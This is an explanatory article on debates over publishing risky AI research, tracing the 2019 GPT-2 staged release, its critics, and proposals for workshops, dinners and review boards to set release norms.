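# Workshops, Dinners and Standing Forums on the Publication of Risky AI Research

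## Open publication in machine learning and the GPT-2 dispute of 2019

Since 2019, AI researchers and policy specialists have met at dinners, invited workshops and sessions alongside large conferences to discuss when and in what form researchers should publish work that others could use to cause harm. Several authors and organisations have proposed holding such meetings regularly, so that each new case does not become a fight on social media. In these discussions, misuse means the deliberate harmful use of research results by someone other than the researchers, and publication norms are a field's shared expectations about what its members publish, when, in how much detail and to whom.

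In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, expectations about publication strongly favour openness. They became a topic of meetings after February 2019, when OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release all of it.

### What researchers share, and why

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field and describes the usual machine learning project. A team takes a familiar method, changes the model's design or training, and tests the result on standard tasks such as reading comprehension or image recognition. It then explains the change and reports the scores in a paper, typically of about eight pages.

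Authors usually post their code as well, on a site such as GitHub. Shevlane likens this code to a biologist's lab notebook, since another scientist needs it to repeat the experiment. Researchers also expect each other to share any new training data, though less strictly. Google and Facebook researchers, for example, have used in-house collections that outsiders cannot see. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. The weights matter less for a small model, because anyone with the code can train a near copy. Training a large one may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so a reader who has the code but no weights may be unable to check the result.

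Researchers value openness partly because it lets them check each other's work and partly because it speeds up research. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, the Stanford language researcher Hugh Zhang credited open code with much of the field's growth, since researchers can build on each other's finished work and anyone with an internet connection can join in. Early leaders of the field created the norm of openness on purpose, according to Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

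An author who publishes openly earns citations but gives up control of the work. Nobody in the process is responsible for asking what else a model could do. Shevlane writes that AI systems leave the lab with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because scientists treat them as knowledge, although they are also working machines.

### Conferences and their workshops

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly through conferences. The most prestigious general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and some areas have their own, such as CVPR for computer vision. Reviewers judge submissions on scientific merit, and researchers may present accepted papers as posters or talks. Labs and universities give these publications heavy weight when they hire or promote. Many researchers also post their papers online during review, which the conferences generally tolerate, so a conference that wanted to stop a dangerous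 paper would often be too late.

A conference workshop is a smaller meeting, usually lasting one day, that runs alongside the main event with its own organisers, programme and papers. Attending costs little for people already at the conference, and the organisers can cover subjects that the main programme has no room for. OpenAI staff, for example, planned to discuss the GPT-2 release at a workshop on AI for social good at ICLR in May 2019.

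Some publication norms are written down, such as the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines, which described including code as best practice. Most are unwritten habits that reviewers reward, and Shevlane stresses that this makes them hard to change centrally. Researchers work across many universities and companies, most of the knowledge needed to build a given system is already public, and no authority can tell everyone to hold back. A lab that withholds a model therefore relies on every other capable lab to do the same.

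### The announcement and the staged release

GPT-2 is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as the lab's previous model. Such a program can also write. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story that featured a biologist from the University of La Paz. In its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that a good sample took a few tries, that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, and that the model could do badly on technical subjects.

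OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to generate text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Its researchers feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

OpenAI did not claim to know that the danger was great. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also wanted GPT-2 to prompt debate about publication norms, which it believed the AI community would eventually have to work out for certain kinds of research, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long been trying to do. OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but thought that withholding it would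 limit how many did so at first and give everyone else more time for discussion.

The February post gave no timetable except a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing increasingly capable versions of a model over time while watching for misuse. The stages were as follows.

| 2019 | Largest version public | Other steps by OpenAI |
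|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger versions, training code and dataset |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners; published sample outputs to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | Published a model legal agreement for sharing between organisations, and a report on coordination |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a detection model with the full weights |

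These are the later parameter counts. OpenAI had first put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The company Hugging Face had adopted a similar policy of restraint, as had a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Research partners at Cornell had tested how convincing GPT-2's text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples beforehand.

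OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, to headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). In support of the release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final increase in size added little. However, partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the model's output, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone.

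That last finding does not show whether the caution was worthwhile. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the slow release may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and by November other labs had published larger models anyway.

### Who objected, and to what

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described a split in the first reactions. Many machine learning researchers saw a deliberate attempt to create hype and a blow to academic openness. People in AI policy and governance largely welcomed the effort to start building norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

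Some of the policy side's approval of OpenAI's decision came from people the lab had consulted beforehand, while most machine learning researchers seem to have learned of the decision along with the general public. OpenAI's February post thanked Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, and the law professors Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof, among others, for comments on drafts. Crootof's article in October praised the lab for fostering a public debate, and thanked two of its staff for conversations that had informed it. This doesn't weaken her argument, and the draft readers also included at least one academic language researcher, Sam Bowman.

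Critics also objected to how OpenAI publicized its decision to withhold the model. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so a wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had used the full model while academics could not. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described many researchers' suspicion that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew a story about danger would get more coverage.

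This is weak evidence of motive. The Next Web, which was critical of the coverage, called the embargo normal practice, and a lab sincerely worried about fake text would also want newspapers to write about it. The milder complaint that the model was nothing special had more merit, since GPT-2 was mostly a larger copy of its predecessor. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, answered that complaint the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he agreed that there was no algorithmic leap, but said that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He argued that, in the history of technology, showing that something can be done is usually harder than the engineering.

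The critics had a stronger case when they said that withholding the model would not work. Howard estimated that if GPT-2 needed about ten times the computing of OpenAI's previous model, 80 graphics processors could train a copy in a month for about $50,000 in rented time, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. A patient team could buy eight processors and do it in ten months for around $20,000. Such sums would shut out students and small organisations but hardly deter a foreign government that wanted to sway an election, which was the misuse he thought most likely. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, argued similarly in a discussion covered by VentureBeat that the policy hurt the researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups.

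Zhang's article in The Gradient went further and argued that secrecy was the wrong defence even where it could work. Society has to restrict access to a physical danger such as a nuclear weapon, he wrote, but a technology that deceives loses most of its power once people know about it. He argued that Photoshop did so little damage because everyone has heard of it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, doubted the comparison with Photoshop because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

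Several groups rebuilt the model over the following months, so the critics were right on that point. But OpenAI had predicted this too, and claimed only to be delaying it. Howard himself counted a delay of a couple of months as a benefit. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would use the extra time.

Critics also argued that the decision harmed science, because outsiders could not easily verify OpenAI's results without the weights. Zhang granted that nobody doubted OpenAI's word, but he said less honest labs would come along, and he feared that others would copy the policy. EFF had the same worry about companies, which already have commercial reasons to keep data and code private and which publish partly because the culture rewards it. Anandkumar told The Verge, in a report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), that the decision had put academics at a big disadvantage.

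EFF set aside the question of whether OpenAI had been right to withhold most of the model, but wanted the lab to give at least academic researchers full access. It also objected that OpenAI had based its decision on a short list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security. That practice, also called coordinated disclosure, means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. No vendor could issue a fix for fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Howard drew on the same practice but was closer to OpenAI's position, because he thought releasing a powerful tool without warning was like publishing a security flaw before anyone could prepare. The staged release later gave EFF something like the end point it had asked for, though there was still no one who could issue a fix.

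### An argument on Twitter and blogs

Almost all of the dispute took place in tweets and blog posts, much of it within two weeks. Anandkumar first responded with a tweet calling the decision "Malicious BS". She then argued on Twitter with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, while other well-known researchers, including Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, mocked the lab. These details come from a blog post by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton. Others suggested that the lab rename itself ClosedAI.

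Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling argument for release. Howard had read many of the responses and found none compelling, because a fair reply would have to engage with what OpenAI's researchers had written, and that took work. His own post and the exchange in The Gradient were attempts to make that argument, as was a live-streamed panel in late February where OpenAI staff met their critics. TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019) presented the panel as a chance for more nuance than a tweet allows.

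Some conversations that affected releases were private. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who had announced on Twitter that he would publish his own copy of the model, dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a dinner on publication norms in March. In a footnote to its August update, OpenAI said that talks between labs were hard to arrange because they required speaking candidly about proprietary systems, it was unclear whom to approach in a given organisation, and there was no obvious process for discussing unreleased research.

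In February EFF had asked researchers from public institutions and companies to reach a consensus before the next such decision, and labs to consult a wider group until they did. By October Crootof was asking who should weigh the risks of a piece of research against its benefits: its authors, their employer, an independent board, a government or an international organisation. She suspected it might be several of them. Neither said where people who disagreed as sharply as Anandkumar and Clark should meet, or who would call them together before a release.

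## The argument for regular meetings and the objections to it

### The written proposals

Proposals for a regular meeting place began before GPT-2 and became more specific after it. In February 2017, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, several universities and a few policy groups met for two days in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew on those discussions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons. Coordinated disclosure in computer security was one precedent for this.

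The report had 26 authors, who disagreed on much and did not settle the question. They listed measures the field could try, including assessing risks before publication and sharing sensitive results only among trusted groups. They also imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until safeguards were ready, while its authors kept the credit for being first. All of this requires people to talk to each other, and the Oxford participants had seen two obstacles that made each other worse. Policymakers often lacked technical understanding, and technical researchers were reluctant to discuss misuse in case it tarnished the field, cost it funding or brought regulation too early. Brundage and colleagues wanted to include civil society, national security experts, businesses, ethicists and the general public in the conversation, but did not specify what form it should take.

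Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University were more definite. In July 2019, in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), they discussed images, audio, video and text that machines generate or alter. They recommended "regular workshops to focus on release challenges", which they pictured at the major conferences. In October, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), they extended the idea to responsible research norms in general and to "all major AI conferences". They started from a conflict between two principles in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One favours restricting publication when misuse would endanger public health or safety, and the other favours keeping AI research open to everyone.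 They named no organiser for the workshops, and listed who should manage and fund such work as an open question.

When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) called for communication channels between AI organisations. The channels were meant for labs to tell each other about unpublished work, which they could hardly do at an open workshop.

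The Partnership on AI, which had co-hosted the dinner of March 2019, asked the field what it would find useful. Its undated feedback form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, listed 13 possible approaches, including an ongoing series of community workshops, a steering committee of experts and an online forum, without endorsing any. Respondents could rate each one on a five-step scale that began at "actively harmful". In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership suggested that the field look into a permanent advisory body like the one that advises the US government on risky biological research. It conceded that such a body would cover only one country, and that the American board's influence on publication was unclear.

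The most detailed plan came from Stanford University and concerned foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Stanford had opened a research centre on these models in 2021 and held a workshop on them. Afterwards Bommasani and Liang (2021) wrote in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that open discourse was necessary for arriving at the right norms. The following May, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, proposed a review board to which outside researchers would apply for access to a model.

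In the proposed process, a developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent. A researcher sends in two or three pages that state the project's aim, the kind of access it needs and how the researcher would manage ethical and security risks. The board's chairs assign at least three reviewers, one of them the developer, who judge the proposal and may question the researcher. The board recommends that the developer approve, reject or defer the request, and the developer makes the final decision. The wider community can see when the developer goes against the recommendation. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a long series of such decisions, much as they do in case law.

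The proposal for this board has the clearest procedure of all the proposals, but it covers only part of the problem. The board would mostly start work after a developer had chosen to offer a model to researchers, so it might not have met in January 2019 to discuss whether OpenAI should announce GPT-2 in the way it did.

### The argument as a whole

No single author makes the full case for regular meetings, but the proposals together do. Arguments about publication go badly on social media. Much of the disagreement comes from beliefs about the world, which discussion can change. Machine learning researchers cannot judge misuse without help from outside their field. A lab that holds back research on its own achieves little if others publish. People who meet repeatedly come to share a vocabulary and trust each other. If these claims are true, the field should arrange to meet before the next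 dispute begins.

### Public criticism and the pretext problem

The debate over GPT-2's release is the main evidence that social media handles these disagreements badly. Howard found little engagement there with OpenAI's reasons. Ovadya and Whittlestone blamed the question people were arguing about. They wrote that debate easily becomes polarised when the only choice is to release or not, and they thought a more nuanced discussion could prevent this.

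Crootof's list of what researchers might weigh has ten headings, including who might suffer a harm, how long it would last, whether the victims would ever learn of it, and what benefits everyone would lose if the work stayed private. That is too much for a tweet, but a blog post could cover it. Blogs and magazines carried some of the best arguments on both sides in 2019, so Twitter's limits don't quite show that workshops are needed.

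Crootof also gave a good reason to keep the argument public. A lab may exaggerate a danger because it wants to keep its work to itself, which she called the pretext problem. But a lab that withholds a model can still be open about what the model can do and why it is being withheld. Outsiders can then weigh the credibility of the lab's reasons against its commercial interests. They will say so if the reasons are laughable, and Crootof thought that researchers define and absorb their norms partly through such criticism. On this view the public dispute over GPT-2 itself helped form norms, and a private dinner might spare a lab with a bad excuse from having to defend it.

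Crootof, however, did not think criticism after the fact was enough. Political and market pressures favour immediate, concentrated benefits over distant, diffuse risks, so she wanted shared principles in place before a case arises, and eventually institutions to apply them. Brundage and colleagues had asked anyone who brings restrictive practices into AI to state their reasons publicly, so that others can evaluate them. A lab could easily consult people before a release and also explain its reasons publicly afterwards.

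A meeting might expose a lab's pretext for withholding a model better than public debate does. Most critics of GPT-2 were guessing at the abilities of a model they could not run. At a meeting, a lab could let outsiders examine a model if they promised to keep what they learned confidential. This works only if the lab invites people inclined to object.

### Beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs

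Whittlestone and Ovadya based their hopes for discussion on a hypothesis about why people disagree. They accepted that someone may treat openness as a fundamental value and oppose any restriction on principle. In most cases, though, they suspected that people weigh openness and caution differently because they hold different beliefs of three types:

- *Beliefs about risks.* Misuse could do great harm, perhaps catastrophic harm. Restriction has dangers too, because it gives a few wealthy research groups and nations more control over AI. In their July paper the two authors added that it can also alarm the public by making an advance look more threatening than it is.
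- *Beliefs about efficacy.* If enough people want a technology, some other group may release it anyway. On the other hand, a delay may leave time to build defences. People also disagree about whether public information helps defenders more than attackers. Spam filters, for example, are said to work better when spammers don't know how they operate.
- *Beliefs about future needs.* Someone who expects far more dangerous systems soon has reason to develop norms now, even if present systems don't need them. Someone who doubts that such systems are coming will see less point in it.

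Most of the GPT-2 dispute fits into this scheme. The complaint that the model was nothing special and EFF's fear that companies would copy the policy were both about risk. Howard's estimate of what it would cost to copy the model was about efficacy. OpenAI's defence relied heavily on future needs. Sorting the dispute this way suggests what evidence would be relevant. Two people who disagree about efficacy can look at how quickly other groups rebuilt the model without either having to give up a principle.

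There is less evidence that discussion changes these beliefs. By 2021 the Partnership on AI had spent two years holding events on publication. It reported that many in the community agreed that they wanted good outcomes from AI but often strongly disagreed about which strategies would work, how to balance open inquiry against possible harm, and how to weigh uncertain consequences. Some researchers thought that the consequences of their work were not their concern. In early 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, still described "widespread disagreement" about how openness affects society. The US government was then collecting views on models whose weights anyone can download.

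The disagreement in 2024 is a reason to doubt that a few years of workshops will bring the field to agreement, but it does not prove that talk is useless. Most of the people who disagreed had presumably never attended a meeting on publication norms, and the models in question were far more capable than GPT-2.

Liang and colleagues did not expect agreement. They wrote that the important question was how the community should decide, and they thought people would find it much easier to reason about one researcher's request to use one model for one purpose than about openness in general. Someone who thinks weights should always be public and someone who thinks they never should be could still agree that a particular university group may study bias in a particular model. This seems more realistic than hoping to change people's general beliefs, but it assumes that developers would bring their cases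 to the board.

### Outside expertise and attention hazards

Ovadya and Whittlestone used voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech, to show how much judgements about misuse depend on knowledge from outside machine learning. A machine learning researcher can say how hard it would be to reproduce a system from the published paper or to remove a safeguard from the system. But whether scammers would use it depends on whether they already use edited recordings, whether one of them could persuade a boss that the new tool is worth paying for, and whether it would fit into the phone scams they already run. It also depends on the telephone system, since in the United States a caller could easily fake the number that appears on the victim's phone. Scammers may also try the tool and give up if the scam brings in little money or the police detect it easily.

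The answers can make a technology look more or less dangerous. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. Realistic images of invented faces had been possible for over a year when websites began to let anyone generate them. People who set up fake accounts already needed portraits, and nobody can trace a generated face by searching for the original photograph.

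Once people have easy access to a harmful tool and have found it useful, others can rarely take it away. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet. The ratchet is an argument for hearing from the experts early, while researchers can still change what they release.

Researchers seem to want the help. The Partnership on AI met some who felt responsible for the effects of their work but ill-equipped to do anything about them. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that OpenAI could do little to track the most skilled attackers, such as state-backed groups, and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to do it.

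The experts could also advise labs without attending a workshop. OpenAI got much of its outside advice through partnerships with universities. The Partnership on AI proposed a database of people who could review papers for possible harms, and Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested paying for expert reviews. A lab in a hurry would probably prefer either of these to waiting for the next conference. But at a workshop, an expert on fraud can address many labs at once, including those that didn't think to ask for advice.

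Regular meetings also mean that people who know how to misuse a technology explain this to an audience. Ovadya and Whittlestone used the term "attention hazard" for the danger that research or discussion draws notice to an idea and so makes someone more likely to act on it. They distinguished it from the dangers of publishing harmful software that anyone can run and of publishing data or code that a skilled person could use to cause harm. The Partnership on AI similarly warned that authors who discuss possible misuses in print may give malicious readers a "roadmap".

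After OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, its staff monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse the model, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to the media attention. These discussions had declined by mid-May. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had the resources or plans to go further. The monitoring would have missed a capable group working in private, so it shows only that the publicity attracted would-be misusers and that the ones OpenAI could see were not dangerous.

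The hazard in that episode came from press coverage, and workshops get far less of it. If meetings kept disputes out of the newspapers, they would reduce attention hazards overall. For published papers, the Partnership on AI suggested that authors could give reviewers their full discussion of misuse and cut parts of it before publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted the field to develop practices for discussing such risks safely.

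They also pointed out a drawback of keeping quiet, which is that public concern may be what pushes social media platforms to develop ways of detecting cloned voices, or phone companies to make numbers harder to fake. A meeting that includes someone from the phone company partly avoids this, because the people who can fix the problem hear about it directly.

### Restraint and defection

When OpenAI was preparing its first announcement of GPT-2, it did not know whether other labs would publish something similar, or how soon. Afterwards it largely could not find out how far the groups copying the model had got. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that labs need to communicate, because the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. They accepted that labs have legitimate reasons, such as confidentiality agreements, for keeping unpublished work private.

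Three years later, Liang and colleagues similarly argued that a single developer could do significant harm by releasing a dangerous model, and that developers tend to spend too little on responsible practices because they gain by moving quickly. By then, developers' release policies had diverged. Meta, the volunteer group EleutherAI and the BigScience project led by Hugging Face released models openly. OpenAI let the public send requests to its models without giving out the weights, and Microsoft did the same for selected academics. Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models.

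Discussion may not lead organisations to adopt similar publication policies. Ovadya and Whittlestone described a "defector problem", in which some organisations agree not to pursue or publish a line of research and others ignore the agreement and gain a competitive edge. The proposed workshops would have no power to stop a release, and the Stanford board could only make recommendations. A developer that already publishes its model weights would have little reason to join a board whose main purpose is to widen access.

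A process without powers may even do harm if people come to rely on it. The Partnership on AI worried that its own recommendations on reviewing research could give researchers a false sense of security, so that they believe they have covered every risk when they have missed a serious one. A friendly workshop could have the same effect.

Crootof answered that no norm gets full compliance. Some researchers already fail to share their work, yet few people conclude that the norm of openness is pointless. Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher who co-wrote the review board proposal, has argued for professional norms in AI on similar grounds. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* endorsed his argument that peer pressure can deter people and buy time for better laws. It mentioned He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce genetically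 altered babies, then lost his job and was sentenced to prison.

He Jiankui's case is weak support for relying on peers. The norm did not stop him, and the state imprisoned him. His case may still show that a profession with a clear rule can recognise a violation at once and refuse to defend the violator. AI researchers had no comparable rule to break in 2019.

The people who copied GPT-2 provide closer evidence for both sides. Conversation persuaded Leahy to keep his replica private, but students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that copying the model was feasible, and that one release made a similar model available to anyone.

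Delay is easier to achieve than prevention. Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that careful release practices could substantially reduce harm just by slowing the spread of a dangerous tool while others prepare, even if they never solve the defector problem. The length of the delay will depend on how many groups can build the tool. If two or three students can build it, a dinner for the large labs will not achieve much, but it could achieve more for a model that only a handful of companies can afford to train. The coordination argument is therefore strongest for the most expensive models and for meetings that include nearly everyone who could build them.

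### A shared vocabulary

Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted researchers to develop standard language for hazards, attackers, defences and forms of release. A workshop might standardise terms like those in their list of release options, which divides the decision into what to release (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). The table compares their options with what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in February 2019.

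| | Options | GPT-2, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A system people can run; a system they can modify; source code; training data; trained models; a paper; ideas for harmful uses | A paper, a small model, the code to generate text with it, and a list of feared misuses |
| Timing | At once; on a set date; after reviews at fixed intervals; after an outside event, such as a replication by another group; in stages of increasing power | The small model at once, with a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months |
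| Distribution | Everyone; people who ask, case by case; people or organisations that have passed a safety audit; trusted groups of researchers who share a repository | The small model to everyone; the full model to a few journalists, according to EFF |

Most choices about what to publish are also matters of degree, since a lab can release more or less of its data, or a stronger or weaker model. OpenAI therefore made several separate decisions when it withheld GPT-2, and a critic can accept some and reject others. EFF's request for academic access, for example, was about distribution.

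The dispute over "responsible disclosure" was largely about timing. EFF wanted a publication date, while OpenAI had offered something closer to a review after a fixed interval. If both sides had had separate terms for these arrangements, OpenAI could have explained why it preferred a review. In the table, OpenAI's list of feared misuses also counts as released material, because Ovadya and Whittlestone treated ideas for harmful use as content that a researcher can describe in more or less detail.

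In October Whittlestone and Ovadya used the same scheme to show that ordinary AI research is less open than its reputation suggests. Few groups always publish systems that others can run, many leave out details that a replication would need, and researchers choose which results to promote and to whom. They usually do so for practical or commercial reasons. Seen this way, caution about misuse looks less like a break with a tradition of complete openness.

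Two authors set out this vocabulary in a short paper, without a workshop, but getting other people to use it is harder. Stanford CRFM's *In response to “On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models”* (2021), a commentary by Sastry, described release as a vast and underexplored range of options that called for diverse expertise. Liang and colleagues took this up the next year and sorted the options by what is released, to whom, when and how. The first three match the 2019 scheme, and "how" adds the developer's duty to maintain a release and hear from its users.

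Three years later, people working on the same problem were still drawing up their own lists. The Partnership on AI found that people in its conversations often confused research ethics, research integrity and the downstream consequences of research, and it wrote an appendix to distinguish them. Its events revealed this confusion, which is some evidence that meetings help with vocabulary, but the evidence would be stronger if people had then agreed on what the terms meant.

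### Trust and invitations

Brundage and colleagues asked how groups could come to trust each other enough to share sensitive results and see a benefit in doing so. None of the proposals answers this in any detail. The reasoning behind regular meetings seems to be that people are franker with those they know and expect to meet again. A lab that gave a misleading account of its unpublished work at one workshop would have to face the same people at the next. A single meeting after each controversy would not have this effect.

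But this kind of trust develops among the people who get invited, who may already have the most influence. Brundage, Clark, Crootof and Dafoe all attended the Oxford workshop in 2017 and co-wrote the report on it. By 2019 Brundage and Clark were at OpenAI, which consulted Crootof and Dafoe before it announced GPT-2. This is normal in a small field, but it left out most machine learning researchers.

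Invitations also matter because they can lead to access to models. Crootof warned that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones, and she thought OpenAI had reduced the problem by sharing with trusted partners. A student or a researcher at a small university has fewer chances to become a trusted partner. If labs agreed at private meetings who could see what, outsiders might reasonably regard the labs as a cartel.

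Whittlestone and Ovadya took this concern seriously and argued that established procedures could reduce it. If people regard the process for publication decisions as legitimate, a lab will find it harder to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. In July they had noted that organisations were already deciding on their own to withhold work, and that researchers often vetted people who requested a model by searching for them on Google. Compared with these practices, a common procedure could make research more open. Conference workshops would also be easier to enter than dinners, since anyone attending the conference could come.

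Liang and colleagues faced the same problem in choosing members for their board. The public would have good reason not to trust a board dominated by developers, but a board that excluded developers might get little done. They wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, and admitted that they would have to experiment to find the right balance. Who can take part also depends on who pays for their time. Companies can send employees to meetings as part of their jobs, and academics often review papers as part of theirs. The Partnership on AI noted that some of the other experts the field needs may have no institution to support such work. The advisers least able to come unpaid may also be the ones who could tell a lab what it has missed.

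## Dinners, invited workshops and standing bodies

### A live panel and a private dinner

Eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the podcast TWIML published an hour-long conversation between the lab and some of its critics. The host, Sam Charrington, had first streamed it live on YouTube. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage represented OpenAI. The other guests were Anima Anandkumar, Robert Munro of the language technology company Lilt, and Stephen Merity. TWIML described some of the guests as among the most outspoken people in the online argument.

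Anandkumar explained her opposition on the panel, VentureBeat reported. She thought a retreat from openness would not help even if the threat was real, because others could reproduce the model from what was already public, including OpenAI's own paper and blog post. Askell and Brundage said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones, which is a much weaker claim than the headlines had attributed to the lab.

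The two positions are compatible. OpenAI's staff were guessing whether good uses would outweigh bad ones, while Anandkumar was judging whether withholding the model would stop anyone from getting it. Whittlestone and Ovadya later distinguished these as beliefs about risks and beliefs about efficacy. The hour-long discussion brought out the difference, but VentureBeat did not report that anyone changed their mind.

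Askell and Brundage also said that OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers or companies access to the full model. By May the lab was sharing larger versions of the model with selected partners. OpenAI already had this idea before the panel, but the panel gave critics an early chance to comment on it, and anyone could watch. However, OpenAI had already made the decision under discussion, and none of the five participants worked for a social media platform, a police force or a newspaper, where people would have had to deal with the fake text.

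In early March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a private dinner where guests discussed imaginary research. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, which the Partnership published on 2 April 2019, that the GPT-2 decision had inspired the event. The hosts wanted to explore whether reviewing research before publication could be workable and productive.

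The guests played the review panel of a fictional technology company and considered whether it should publish an AI advance that had possible malicious uses. The advance consisted of a research paper, code, training data and a trained model. The groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in models for conversation and reading comprehension. The Partnership's working group on AI's social and societal influences had run the same exercise at its own meeting, and the published conclusions draw on both sessions.

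Discussing hypothetical cases let people from different labs talk despite the secrecy that had made such talks hard to arrange. A guest from a rival company could say what she would do with a video generator without revealing whether her employer had one. Participants also didn't have to defend decisions they had already announced.

### What the reviewers considered

Some of the questions were ordinary risk assessment. Participants asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, whether institutions or individuals would do it, and how well anyone could prevent it. They also asked what the world would lose if publication were delayed, and whether a different publication strategy could improve the balance of good and bad uses.

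They then asked what a review could achieve when other labs might be making similar progress. Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that a single organisation probably could not keep a result from appearing at all, and that refusing to publish might delay it by only a few months or years. They suggested thinking about delays and how people could use them to prepare. Several participants doubted that a company could hold a result back even that long, because news of a large project may leak and force a decision before the company is ready.

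It therefore mattered who would use the delay. The participants borrowed the idea of disclosure from computer security, and asked how much warning defenders would need and whether a few central organisations could put the defences in place. Leibowicz and colleagues conceded that the analogy is inexact, since few security bugs are as widespread and structural as the arrival of synthetic video.

Many of the participants also said that it is easier to shape a technology while designing it than after finishing it. If a project is likely to do serious harm, a lab may do better not to start it than to spend heavily and then withhold the result. By January 2019 OpenAI already had a trained model, so a meeting called then could only have discussed how to release it. To influence the design of research, a forum would have to hear about projects months or years earlier, when labs are least willing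 to talk about them.

Leibowicz and colleagues listed these considerations but not the groups' verdicts. The verdicts would have been useful, because an even split among groups reviewing the same video generator would suggest that review panels are unreliable even when everyone on them asks sensible questions. The exercise also left out much of what makes real decisions hard, since the fictional company had no actual rival about to publish first and no researchers whose careers depended on the paper.

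### A poll of 20 researchers

After the dinner the organisers published the results of a short survey of 20 AI researchers, which they called an unscientific sample. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues called all three groups significant but did not give their sizes. They reported a consensus that if the community chose to restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review so that organisations did not each design their own.

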